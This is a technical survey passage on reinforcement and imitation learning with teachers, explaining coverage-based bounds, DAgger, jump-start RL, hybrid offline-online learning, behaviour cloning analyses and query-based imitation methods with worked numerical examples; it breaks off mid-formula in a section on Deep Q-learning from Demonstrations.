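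Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee that is "agnostic", meaning that it holds even if the true system is outside the class of models. The guarantee depends on how well the best model in the class fits the data.

It also depends on coverage, which they define as a ratio. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and let ν(s, a) be the share of the data that concerns this pair. Then

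c(π) = the largest value of d(s, a)/ν(s, a) over all state-action pairs.

If a policy spends 40% of its time on a pair that makes up 10% of the data, the ratio for that pair is 4. If it spends even 1% of its time on a pair that never appears in the data, c(π) is infinite. Data drawn from the policy itself give c(π) = 1.

Ross and Bagnell first analyse a learner that collects all its data from ν, fits a model once and plans with it. Let e be the model's average error on the data, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true next-state probabilities. Compared with any other policy π′, the learned policy π̂ loses at most

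planning error + ½ · (c(π̂) + c(π′)) · K · e, where K = γR/(1−γ)²

and R is the range of possible rewards per step. The term c(π′) is unavoidable, because a learner can't hope to match a policy whose route is missing from the data. The term c(π̂) is the real weakness. Nobody knows in advance which policy the planner will choose, and, as with the delivery cart's back gate, planning tends to pick out the model's overestimates. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound is tight, so a learner of this kind can end up arbitrarily worse than the teacher whose data it used.

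### Half of the data from the teacher

Their remedy adapts DAgger, an imitation method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell had published in 2011.

1. The learner plans with its current model.
2. It collects a batch of observations. For each one, it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to sample from ν, which can be the teacher's policy, or from a run of its own current policy.
3. It adds the batch to all the earlier data, refits the model and returns to step 1.

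The best policy found in this way loses at most

planning error + c(π′) · K · (e_min + r),

where e_min is the average error of the best model in the class on all the data collected, and r is a term that shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The term c(π̂) has disappeared.

The proof splits the loss into two parts. First, the model may undervalue π′. This part depends on the model's errors where π′ goes, which are at most c(π′) times its errors on the samples from ν. Second, the model may overvalue the learner's policy. This part depends on its errors where that policy goes, which is where the other half of the batch comes from. Both parts are therefore small if the model fits both halves well. With γ = 0.9 and rewards from 0 to 5, K is 450, so a model error of 0.001 and a coverage ratio of 4 give a loss of at most 1.8, apart from planning error and r.

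If the procedure fails despite good coverage and planning, then no model in the class fits the combined data, and an engineer knows to look for a better class. The teacher has to keep contributing, because half of every batch comes from ν, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method needs the teacher only for the first demonstration.

For finite MDPs, Ross and Bagnell's bound on the number of samples is smaller than R-max's by a factor of about R/(ε(1−γ)²), ignoring constants and logarithms. With R = 5, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the factor is 1,000. Their method has the advantage only when coverage is good, because its guaranteed loss is about c(π′) · ε instead of ε.

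### The helicopter in simulation

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, which has 21 state variables and four controls. The first task was to hover in strong random disturbances. In one version, the controls also took effect one time step late. No model based only on the current state can describe such a delay, so the true system lay outside the model class.

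The learners collected 100 observations per round, for 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it. Ross and Bagnell tried three sources for ν: small random departures from the desired path, a teacher's flights, and the same teacher with noise added to its controls. The iterative method learned to hover well with all three, but the learner that fitted its model only once did so with just one source in each version. Abbeel and Ng's procedure improved at first and then stopped improving, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of demonstrations after the first round.

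The second task was four full circles of a funnel with the nose pointing inwards, with 500 observations per round. Again the iterative method did well with every source of data, and Abbeel and Ng's procedure improved only slightly.

In the hovering task, the learner eventually outperformed its teacher. The teacher was a controller that Ross and Bagnell computed from the simulator's equations, simplified around the hovering position. The disturbances kept pushing the helicopter into states where that simplification was inaccurate, and the learner fitted its model to data from those states.

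### What coverage does instead of optimism

R-max's optimism ensures that the model never undervalues the best policy, so any plan that disappoints must include something the model overvalued.

Data that cover one good policy have nearly the same effect as optimism. They keep the model's estimate of that policy's value close to the truth, so when the greedy plan does poorly, the model must again be wrong about something the learner encountered while following it. Optimism keeps the model from undervaluing any policy, whereas the data do so only for the policies they cover, which is enough if one of those is good.

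Coverage also means the learner doesn't have to measure its own uncertainty. A learner that stores values in a table can measure uncertainty by counting visits, but one that processes camera images with a neural network has no such counts. Even when values are a weighted sum of known features, finding the action with the largest exploration bonus can be computationally intractable.

### A corridor of 20 steps

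An example is a corridor with 20 steps and 10 possible actions at each. One action leads to the next step, and any other ends the attempt. The only reward comes after the last step. A learner that chooses at random succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰ per attempt, so at a million attempts per second it would need about three million years on average. A greedy learner that starts with every value at zero does no better, because every failure earns the predicted zero and leaves all the actions tied.

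Now suppose a teacher can walk the corridor. The teacher takes the learner to step 20, and the learner guesses the last action until it finds the reward, which takes about 10 tries on average. The teacher then stops at step 19. The learner guesses there and, if it is right, finishes with the action it has already learned. The teacher keeps stopping one step earlier, and the learner needs about 10 tries for each step, or about 200 in all.

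An unreliable teacher can be enough. If each of its actions is right with probability 0.9, it reaches step 20 in only 13.5% of attempts, which gives a coverage ratio of 7.4 at that step. The learner then needs about 74 attempts to learn the last action and about 650 to learn the whole corridor. After that, the learner succeeds every time, although the teacher succeeds in only 12% of attempts.

An optimistic learner that knew the corridor was deterministic would also solve it quickly without a teacher, because it would never repeat a wrong action and there are only 180 of them. The teacher therefore saves no attempts compared with optimism here, but it makes random guessing good enough, which matters when the learner can't tell what it has already tried.

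### Jump-start reinforcement learning

Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) generalized this backward procedure in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*. The teacher, which they call the guide-policy, acts for the first h steps of each episode, and the learner acts for the rest. Whenever the combined performance is good enough, h decreases, until the learner acts alone. The teacher can be any policy that chooses actions from observations, including a hand-written program.

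Their lower bound uses a similar corridor with two actions per step, adapted from Koenig and Simmons (1993). A learner that starts with all its value estimates at zero and explores by occasionally acting at random needs at least 2^H attempts on average to see the reward, where H is the number of steps.

The upper bound requires the teacher to visit the states that an optimal policy visits, with a coverage ratio of at most C. The ratio depends only on states, so the teacher's actions can be wrong. For example, a teacher that always reaches step 20 and then always chooses a wrong action earns no reward but still covers every state the optimal policy visits.

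In the proof, the learner settles one step at a time, starting from the last. Since it has already fixed its later actions, each stage is a contextual bandit, a problem in which the learner sees a state, makes a single choice and receives a reward. The total loss is the sum of the losses from these single choices in the states that an optimal policy visits. Coverage makes each of them at most C times the loss in the states the teacher visits, where the learner has practised. With a suitable bandit method, the loss after T episodes is of the order of

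C · H^(5/2) · S^(1/2) · A / T^(1/2),

where A is the number of actions and S is the largest number of states that the teacher visits at any one step. For the corridor with a perfect teacher, C and S are both 1, and ignoring the constant, a loss of 0.5 takes 1.28 billion episodes. That is far more than the 200 of the direct calculation but far fewer than 10²⁰.

In their experiments, Uchendu and colleagues used a looser version in which the learner updates all its later actions together. They added it to existing methods that learn from stored data and then practise. The tasks included steering a simulated four-legged robot through mazes, opening a door with a simulated hand, and picking up objects with a simulated arm guided by camera images.

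| Task | Data available at the start | Score without jump-start | Score with jump-start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 10,000 steps | 0.1 | 16.7 |
| Medium maze | 100,000 steps | 32.8 | 86.7 |
| Medium maze | 1 million steps | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| Large maze | 100,000 steps | 2.6 | 36.3 |
| Opening a door | 100,000 steps | 50.2 | 28.5 |
| Grasping any object | 20 demonstrations | 0% | 91% |
| Grasping a chosen object | 20 demonstrations | 29% | 54% |

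The method helped most when data were scarce but sufficient to train a usable teacher. With only 1,000 steps of data, every learner scored zero in the medium maze. With a million steps, the ordinary method already did well. On the door task, jump-start made the final result worse.

A variant that chose h at random in each episode usually reached similar final scores in the grasping tasks, although it learned more slowly at first. Most of the benefit in these tasks seems to come from starting in good states, and less from the order in which the learner meets them. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (Mehra, 2025) used a few demonstrations and a simulator that can restart from any state, and also found that the choice of starting states greatly affects learning speed. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*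 (2026) replaces the schedule for h with a single number, the teacher's share of control, which the algorithm adjusts together with the learner's policy. The share falls to zero as the learner improves.

### Learning from old and new data together

Jump-start requires a teacher that can act during training. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) requires only a stored data set, and its learner starts every episode at the ordinary starting point. Its algorithm, Hy-Q, estimates the value of each action without a model of the environment and gives no bonus for exploration. In each round, the learner runs the greedy policy for its current estimates, adds the new observations to the data, and refits the estimates to the old and new data together.

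A correct estimate of an action's value equals the average immediate reward plus the average estimate for the best action in the next state. The Bellman error is the gap between an estimate and this sum. If the error is small on the old data, the estimates don't undervalue a good policy that the data cover. If the error is also small along the learner's own runs, the estimates don't overvalue the greedy policy. When both hold, the greedy policy is nearly as good as the best policy covered by the old data. Otherwise, the learner's runs have reached something new, and the learner learns from those runs.

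Song and colleagues' theorem rests on three main assumptions about the problem:

- The old data cover a good policy, as measured by a transfer coefficient C. This compares the Bellman error along the good policy with the error on the old data, and it can be finite even when the coverage ratio is infinite.
- The class of value functions is "Bellman complete", which means that it contains the correct answer to every regression problem the algorithm may set.
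- The environment has a limited "bilinear rank" d. Roughly, d is the number of independent ways in which the estimates can be wrong along the learner's own runs.

The average loss per round over T rounds is then on the order of C · V_max · H · √(d · log(|F|/δ)/T), where V_max is the largest possible total reward and |F| is the number of candidate value functions. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. The algorithm must also keep using the old data, in about equal proportion to the new. Song and colleagues took this rule from Ross and Bagnell because a learner that uses the old data only at the start can gradually forget it.

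A small example shows why the learner needs new data. From a starting room, one door leads to room B, where both actions earn 1. The other leads to room C, where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. The old data cover the starting room and room B, the only rooms that one optimal policy visits. Room C is worth as much as room B if the learner takes the right action there, but the old data don't show which action that is. A learner limited to old data may therefore choose room C and then take the wrong action. Hy-Q also collects new data, so it observes the reward of 0 the first time it takes that action.

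Song and colleagues tested Hy-Q on a lock with 100 steps and 10 actions, where a random attempt succeeds with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In one data set, the states came from the optimal policy but the actions were random, so imitating the data was useless. The coverage ratio was still only 10, because one action in ten was correct. Hy-Q solved the lock with 500,000 old observations and at most 25 million new ones, five to ten times fewer in total than the best existing exploration method needed. An imitation learner and a pessimistic learner that used only old data both failed.

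Song and colleagues also tested Hy-Q on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare. With 100,000 old observations, Hy-Q needed less than a tenth of the new experience required by Random Network Distillation, an exploration method designed for the game. Hy-Q was also the only method that performed well when half of the old data came from a random policy. But the other half came from a policy they had trained with Random Network Distillation, so the comparison doesn't count the exploration needed to train the teacher.

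### How much the old data can save

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, worked out how much old data can help, with lower bounds that match their algorithm's performance up to logarithmic factors. Their learner still explores optimistically. With N₀ old episodes and N₁ new ones, the loss of its final policy shrinks as

1/√(N₀/C + N₁),

where C is a coverage coefficient for the optimal policy. Each old episode is therefore worth 1/C of a new one. With 900 old episodes, 100 new ones and C = 1, the expression is 0.032, compared with 0.1 without the old data. With C = 9, it is 0.071.

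The regret during learning, by contrast, falls only if the old data cover the inferior policies, because an optimistic learner would otherwise try them. If the data come only from an optimal policy that shares nothing with the inferior ones, the regret still grows as √N₁, as it would without old data. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, such data even made the regret slightly worse, because the learner's optimism led it to favour the actions missing from the data.

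This is consistent with the idea that a teacher can replace exploration. Huang and colleagues want a guarantee that holds whether or not the old policy was the best one, so their learner can't simply trust the teacher and has to check the alternatives. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) proves the complementary result for environments that the learner observes only partly. If a purely greedy learner has at least c²T old runs, where c is the coverage ratio for the optimal policy, its regret over T steps is of order √T, apart from errors in its calculations. It therefore matches the growth rate of optimism without any deliberate exploration. This takes a lot of good data, since c = 3 and T = 10,000 require 90,000 runs.

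A learner that relies more on its teacher can do even better. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the demonstrations limit which policies the learner considers, and the bound on regret becomes as small as desired with enough good demonstrations. The bound includes the chance of meeting a poorly covered state-action pair, which is of the order of TH · √(|S|²|A| · log n/n) for n demonstrations. With 10 states, 2 actions, H = 10 and T = 1,000, reducing this chance to 0.1 would take about 6 × 10¹³ demonstrations, ignoring the constant factor.

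If the environment has changed since the teacher's runs, the policy that was best then may be poor now, and data that covers it is no longer enough. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) shows this with a counterexample. Its algorithm's regret bound is the smaller of two terms, one for using the old data and one for ignoring it, so misleading data cannot make the guarantee worse than that of learning from scratch.

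### When the demonstrations miss the good region

If the corridor's teacher always fails at step 11, the learner can start from there but still has to guess ten actions in a row, which succeeds once in 10 billion attempts. The coverage ratio is then infinite, so neither the jump-start theorem nor Ross and Bagnell's bound guarantees anything about completing the corridor. A bad teacher can also be worse than none. In an example from Uchendu and colleagues, a guide-policy that stands still in a small maze hinders the learner until the teacher's turn has shrunk to nothing.

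Language models have the same difficulty when their training rewards only complete success. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that such training stalls if the starting model almost never produces the desired behaviour. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that, for a simple class of policies, the data required by passive exploration can grow with the starting policy's coverage ratio. An algorithm that explores deliberately needs only a polynomial amount of data, however poor the coverage, but the known algorithms of this kind require too much computation.

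Full coverage is not always necessary in practice. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes an experiment that restarted a learner from only some of the teacher's states. States from the teacher's short runs worked as well as the full set, but the learner failed to solve the task with states from the long runs, so the number of demonstrations is a poor guide to their value.

A perfect teacher's data can still be narrow. In the corridor, they cover 20 of the 200 state-action pairs and omit the 180 wrong actions. As with the cart's back gate, the learner's initial estimates determine whether it ever tries those actions. Huang and colleagues recommend data from a good policy when only the final result matters, and data from a variety of inferior policies when failures during learning also matter. Whoever or whatever collects the data from inferior policies has to make those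 mistakes in the process.

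## From 2015: learners that ask which action to take

The learners described so far observe rewards or know the reward function, so they can discover for themselves that a plan has failed. In imitation learning, the learner sees no reward and learns only from the teacher's actions. It usually aims to do about as well as the teacher.

### Copying recorded actions

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which the learner trains a classifier on the teacher's traces to predict the teacher's action from the state. The method needs no model of the environment and no exploration.

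The classifier learns only from states that the teacher visited, but once it is in control, its own actions determine which states it reaches. Suppose it copies the teacher correctly with probability 0.999 at each step along the teacher's route, but a single wrong action takes it to states the teacher never visited, where all its actions are wrong. In a run of 100 steps it takes 4.9 wrong actions on average, whereas 100 separate predictions along the teacher's route would contain 0.1 mistakes on average. In a run of 200 steps it takes 18.8 wrong actions, nearly four times as many.

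Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that regret can grow this way, with the square of the horizon. If the learner errs with probability ε in states the teacher visits, and the loss per step is at most 1, the learner's total loss over H steps can exceed the teacher's by up to H²ε.

### DAgger

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger ("Dataset Aggregation"), an algorithm that collects the teacher's answers in the states that the learner itself reaches.

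1. The teacher performs the task, and the learner fits a policy to the traces.
2. The learner runs its current policy. For every state on the way, the teacher names the action it would have taken.
3. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier data, fits a new policy and returns to step 2.
4. After the last round, the learner keeps whichever of its policies does best in a final test.

The best of these policies does worse than the teacher by at most about uHε plus a constant, where u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The error ε is now that of the single policy that best fits the teacher's answers, measured over the states visited in all the rounds. With H = 200, ε = 0.001 and u = 3, uHε is 0.6. If a mistake cannot be corrected, u can be as large as H, and the advantage over behaviour cloning disappears.

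Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a person steered a kart around a floating track. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all alike and rarely included recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 observations each, DAgger's kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the cloned policy often got stuck against one. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but the teacher then supplied actions for those positions, from which later policies learned to get free.

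Giving these answers is a lot of work if the teacher is a person. DAgger queries the teacher in every state it visits, which came to 5,000 queries per round in the Mario experiment. The answers are probably also worse when a person names the right steering angle while a program drives, because the person feels no response from the wheel.

### How much of the gap is real

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the apparent gap between the two methods came from how earlier analyses counted errors. Their learner uses ordinary behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is already common in practice. It chooses the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The product of these probabilities along a trace is the probability the policy gives to the teacher's whole sequence of choices, so the learner fits entire traces.

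Let ρ be the probability that the learner and a deterministic teacher choose different actions at any point in a run. They act identically until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever of them is in control, and an estimate from the teacher's runs also applies to the learner's. A run with no disagreement earns the teacher's reward, and any other run loses at most R, the range of possible total rewards, so the regret is at most R·ρ.

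Earlier analyses bounded the average error per step and then multiplied by H, in case each error ruined a separate run. Foster and colleagues bound the share of ruined runs directly. With n traces and |Π| candidate policies, the regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

For a million candidate policies, 1,000 traces, R = H = 100 and δ = 0.05, the new bound is 14. The older bound is 168 even without its constant factor, although the most that can be lost is 100. Doubling the horizon doubles the new bound but quadruples the old one. An error of 0.001 per step still does as much damage as in the example above, but the new analysis guarantees a smaller risk of such damage for a given number of traces.

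No interactive method can do better in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner has regret of at least order H/n, even if it can query the teacher at every step and recover from a wrong action with a loss of at most 1 in total reward.

Their result requires that the candidate policies include the teacher's and that the learner use the same parameters at every step. If the learner fits a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows with H, the bound becomes quadratic again, and DAgger can again do better. If the teacher acts partly at random, the regret shrinks only as 1/√n.

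In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not noticeably increase the cloned policy's regret when total rewards were scaled to the same range. The learner's neural network had the same design as the teacher's, so it could represent the teacher's policy. The kart's controller, by contrast, was a linear function of a small image and could hardly have reproduced a person's steering exactly, which may be why extra laps did not help it.

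Foster and colleagues also give examples in which interaction helps for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one, the teacher chooses its opening move by a very complicated rule, but the right response to any opening is simple. A cloning learner has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can make a poor opening move and learn to correct it. In another, one state reveals which of two policies the teacher follows. The teacher never visits that state, so its traces omit it, and nothing in DAgger directs the learner there. A learner that deliberately explores can find the state and identify the right policy within a few episodes, so exploration can be valuable even when a teacher answers every query.

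The comparison also depends on how one counts the teacher's work. Foster and colleagues count episodes, so a run in which the teacher answers 100 queries counts the same as one demonstration of 100 steps. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual states instead, so the learner benefits from choosing its queries carefully. They prove that a version of DAgger that asks about one state per round can beat behaviour cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. In simulated control tasks, interactive learners consistently did better than cloning as long as answering a query did not take the teacher much more effort than demonstrating a step.

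### Asking when confidence is low

*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) describes a practical method from 2009 for choosing queries. The learner checks two thresholds before every action. If either check fails, the learner pauses and asks the teacher to demonstrate an action.

The distance threshold detects unfamiliar states. The learner measures the distance from the current state to the most similar demonstrated one, and asks the teacher which action to take if this is more than three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations. A classifier's confidence is not enough to detect unfamiliar states. If the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle, where there is no data.

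The confidence threshold detects ambiguous states, where the teacher has taken different actions in similar situations. To set it, the learner tests its classifier on demonstrations it has set aside and averages the classifier's confidence on the ones it gets wrong. The learner sets a separate threshold for each boundary between actions, because a single threshold may produce too many queries in one part of the state space and too few in another.

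Suppose the classifier wrongly chose "move left" three times, with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The threshold for that boundary is then the average, 0.7, so the learner would still carry out another mistake made with a confidence of 0.8. Chernova and Veloso chose the average to avoid overreacting to noisy data, and they mention the maximum as a more cautious alternative. To deal with confident mistakes, they let the teacher correct an action after the learner has taken it. The learner stores the correction with the state in which it made the mistake.

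They tested the method in a driving simulator. The car travelled at 60 mph while all other traffic moved at 20 to 40 mph, and the learner could only keep the car in its lane or move it one lane left or right. Every version of the learner started with the same 300 demonstrations, which took about a minute to record.

| How the demonstrations were chosen | Total demonstrations | Time in collision in the final test |
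|---|---|---|
| The teacher guessed what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| The learner asked, using one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| The learner asked, using several adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| The teacher corrected mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| The learner asked and the teacher corrected mistakes | 703 | 0% |

With adjustable thresholds, the learner needed 204 demonstrations beyond the first 300 before it stopped asking. It was still causing collisions at that point, typically by merging too close to another car. It was confident in these manoeuvres, so neither threshold triggered a query. In the combined method, the learner's requests accounted for 83% of all demonstrations, but the teacher's corrections made up 73% of the last 100.

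Corrections alone required fewer demonstrations than the combined method, but they required the teacher's constant attention and led to 278 collisions during training, compared with 188. Asking therefore prevented many mistakes, though far from all. The evidence comes from one simulator and one teacher, who was also one of the researchers, so small differences, such as 504 versus 547, mean little.

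The thresholds can also cause pointless queries. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, a teacher may sometimes go left and sometimes right. The learner's confidence there stays low, so it keeps querying the teacher even though either action is correct.

### Comparing actions in pairs

In 2015, *KWIK Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan and Ravindran) proposed replacing such thresholds with a guarantee. The learner must detect when it is uncertain, as in the KWIK framework, but it may make any number of mistakes between actions that are almost equally good.

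The learner tries to infer the teacher's reward function. Each action in each state has k known features, such as whether it leads into a puddle or to the goal, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The weights w are unknown. The long-run value of an action is then also a weighted sum,

Q(s, a) = w · φ_Q(s, a),

where φ_Q(s, a) is the discounted total of each feature that the learner can expect after taking action a in state s. Nagarajan and Ravindran assume that the learner is given φ_Q. This is a strong assumption, because calculating these totals normally requires knowing the effects of actions and the policy that the learner will follow afterwards.

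In each state, the learner goes through the actions one at a time and keeps a candidate for the best.

1. The first action becomes the candidate.
2. The learner subtracts the candidate's φ_Q from that of the next action and gives the difference, x, to a classifier.
3. The classifier predicts the sign of w · x, which is +1 if the new action is better and −1 if it is worse, or it outputs "I don't know".
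4. After an "I don't know", the learner asks the teacher which of the two actions is better, and the classifier learns from the answer.
5. If the prediction or the teacher's answer is +1, the new action becomes the candidate. The learner repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has considered every action, and then takes the final candidate.

The original KWIK condition, that each prediction be within ε of the truth, makes no sense for an output that can only be +1 or −1. Nagarajan and Ravindran instead require, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

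- every prediction has the correct sign whenever |w · x| is greater than a margin m, and
- the number of "I don't know" answers is at most polynomial in 1/m, 1/δ and k.

The classifier can make any number of mistakes inside the margin, whereas Sayedi and colleagues' predictors could make only a limited number, but anywhere. If the classifier had to be right about every tiny difference, it might have to keep asking forever about nearly tied actions. The margin lets a robot pass an obstacle on either side without asking.

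### Why the chosen action is good enough

The learner sets m = ε/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions, so that its final choice is ε-optimal. If ε = 0.1 and there are three actions, m is 0.05. Suppose the actions' true values are 0.68, 0.64 and 0.60, and the learner considers them in that order. It can wrongly replace the first with the second and then the second with the third, because each pair differs by only 0.04. It then ends up with the worst action, but the loss of 0.08 is still less than ε.

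The general proof is by induction. Nagarajan and Ravindran claim that after the learner has considered i actions, the candidate is at most (i − 1)·m worse than the best of them. This is true for i = 1, when the candidate is the only action considered. Suppose it is true for i, and the learner compares the candidate with one more action.

- If the learner switches, the new action is at most m worse than the old candidate. It is therefore at most (i − 1)·m + m = i·m worse than the best of the first i actions. If the new action is itself the best, the learner loses nothing.
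- If the learner does not switch, the new action is at most m better than the candidate. The candidate is then at most m worse than the new action and, as before, at most (i − 1)·m worse than the best of the others.

In both cases, the loss is at most i·m. After all the actions, it is at most (|A| − 1)·m = ε.

This proof covers only states in which the classifier makes every comparison itself. When the learner asks the teacher, its choice depends on a single answer, which may be wrong. The bound also applies to each decision separately. If the Q-values are those of an optimal policy, a loss of ε at every step can add up to a total loss of ε/(1 − γ), which is 1 when ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

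### Twelve thousand queries on a line

The method requires a classifier that satisfies the modified condition. Nagarajan and Ravindran construct one for inputs on a line of length 1, where a single unknown point separates the +1 labels from the −1 labels. The teacher's answers can be almost random close to that point, but at a distance of at least ε_T, each answer must be correct with probability greater than 1/2 + ε_Y/2. They assume that 4ε_T < 2ε < ε_Y, so for ε = 0.1 the teacher must be right more than 60% of the time everywhere except within 0.05 of the point.

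The classifier divides the line into 2/ε segments. It outputs "I don't know" in a segment until it has about (1/ε²)·ln(2/(εδ)) answers there, then predicts the majority answer. If a segment lies entirely outside the teacher's unreliable zone, then with probability at least 1 − εδ/2, the share of correct answers is at least 1/2 + ε_Y/2 − ε, which is more than half. The failure probabilities across all 2/ε segments add up to at most δ. Segments that overlap the unreliable zone are within ε of the separating point, where the condition allows mistakes.

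The total number of queries is therefore of order

(1/ε³) · ln(2/(εδ)).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there are 20 segments, and each needs about 100 × ln 400 ≈ 599 answers, or about 12,000 queries in all, up to a constant factor. Hoeffding's inequality reduces this to about 6,000. Nearly all of these queries are needed because of noise, since a teacher who was never wrong would only have to answer once per segment.

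These figures apply to a choice between two actions, when the margin equals ε. With 11 actions, the margin shrinks to 0.01, and the same formula gives about 17 million queries.

Nagarajan and Ravindran prove a polynomial bound only in one dimension. Dividing a k-dimensional space in the same way would produce about (2/ε)^k cells, which is exponential in the number of features. A single feature is also too few for an interesting reward problem, because the learner would only have to find the sign of the feature's weight. The paper leaves classifiers for more dimensions to future work and reports no experiments, so its main result is a reduction showing that a suitable classifier would be enough for safe imitation, without proving that one exists.

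### Bounding regret and queries together

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, obtain bounds for much more general problems by making stronger assumptions about the teacher's noise. They assume that some model in a known class gives the probabilities of the teacher's answers. Here, "margin" means the gap between the probabilities of the teacher's most likely and second most likely answers.

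They begin with single decisions, in which an adversary presents a situation and the learner chooses an action and decides whether to query the teacher. The learner considers every model still consistent with the answers so far. It queries only if the best action under some of these models might differ from the best action under its current estimate.

With two actions, one number from −1 to 1 describes the teacher's preference. Suppose the learner's estimate is 0.3, so it expects the teacher to choose the second action 65% of the time. If the consistent models differ from this estimate by at most 0.2, the true value lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the learner does not ask. If they can differ by 0.4, the true value might be negative, so the learner asks.

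This rule replaces the KWIK condition. With high probability, whenever the learner does not ask, it takes the action the teacher favours, however small the margin. Its prediction may be wrong when it does ask, so the theorem bounds the total regret, measured as extra wrong predictions of the teacher's answers. For any ε, the proof divides the T rounds into three groups.

- In rounds where the teacher's margin is at most ε, a wrong choice costs at most ε. If there are T_ε such rounds, they cost at most ε·T_ε in total.
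- The other rounds without a query cost nothing.
- In the other rounds with a query, a wrong choice means that the estimate was off by more than ε. The learner's regression method keeps the total squared error below some limit L, so these rounds cost at most about L/ε.

The regret is therefore of order ε·T_ε + L/ε, and the number of queries is of order T_ε + L·E/ε². Here E is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of situations in which, for each situation, some model is nearly right about all the earlier ones but wrong about that one.

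For linear models with d features, L is about d·ln T and E is about d. Ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors, if d = 5 and the margin always exceeds 0.2, then over a million rounds the regret is about 345 and the learner queries the teacher about 8,600 times, which is less than 1% of the rounds.

Other classes have a far larger eluder dimension. For the lock with 20 tumblers, it is at least 1,048,575. The regret bound stays small because it does not include E, but the bound on queries becomes too large to be useful. A mistake-bound learner and a KWIK learner differ in the same way on that lock. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any learner with low regret needs a number of queries that grows with a quantity closely related to the eluder dimension.

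### A noisy teacher over many steps

Sekhari and colleagues then extend the method to tasks with H steps, where noise in the teacher's actions makes recorded traces much less useful. They construct a problem in which the number of traces needed by any learner that relies on them alone grows as 2^H. For example, a teacher that chooses the right action with probability 5/8 makes 20 correct choices in a row in only about one of every 12,000 runs, so its traces rarely show the last part of the best route. A learner that follows the route itself can ask the teacher in the same state many times and take the most common answer.

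This does not contradict Foster and colleagues' finding that interaction offers no general advantage even with a random teacher. Foster and colleagues compare the learner with the teacher as it behaves, mistakes included, while Sekhari and colleagues compare it with a better policy, which always takes the teacher's most likely action.

Their algorithm, RAVIOLI, applies the query rule at every step. Its bounds count low-margin states only if this better policy would visit them. A human driver can therefore be unsure how to handle a skid without weakening the guarantee, as long as good driving never leads to a skid.

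In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, RAVIOLI learned more slowly than DAgger but made far fewer queries. It also learned from groups of up to five teachers, none of which could do the task alone. Each teacher chose good actions only when the cart was in a certain range of positions and acted at random elsewhere.

The query rule is hard to apply exactly because the learner has to search all the models consistent with its data. Sekhari and colleagues know of no efficient way to do this beyond simple classes such as linear functions. For the pole, they trained a small neural network to look for a model that disagreed with the current estimate but still fitted the data. They balanced these two aims with a setting chosen by hand, and low values mostly led to poor performance. The theorem does not cover this approximation. If the search misses a model that disagrees, the learner acts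 without asking, as Chernova and Veloso's overconfident car did.

At each step, RAVIOLI also takes its chosen action and moves to the next state before deciding whether to query the teacher about the state it has left. The answer improves its choices in later episodes but comes too late to prevent a mistake at that step. Chernova and Veloso's learner and the KWIK learner ask before acting, which matters if a wrong action can do permanent damage.

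## From 2017: demonstrations in games, robots and language models

Since 2017, researchers have given demonstrations to large neural networks that take screen images or text as input. Most of the guarantees described so far do not apply to these learners, so researchers have to test by experiment whether a teacher can replace exploration at this scale. The most direct evidence comes from training similar learners with and without demonstrations.

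### A few minutes of Atari

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) described DQfD, in which a neural network estimates the long-run value of every action from the screen image. A person played each of 42 Atari games 3 to 12 times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game.

The learner first trains on these traces alone. Most actions never appear in them, so the network's values for those actions are arbitrary, and a value that happens to be high would spread to earlier states. This is the delivery cart's back gate again. Hester and colleagues prevent it with an extra penalty in each recorded state s:

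the largest value over all actions a of [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a_T).

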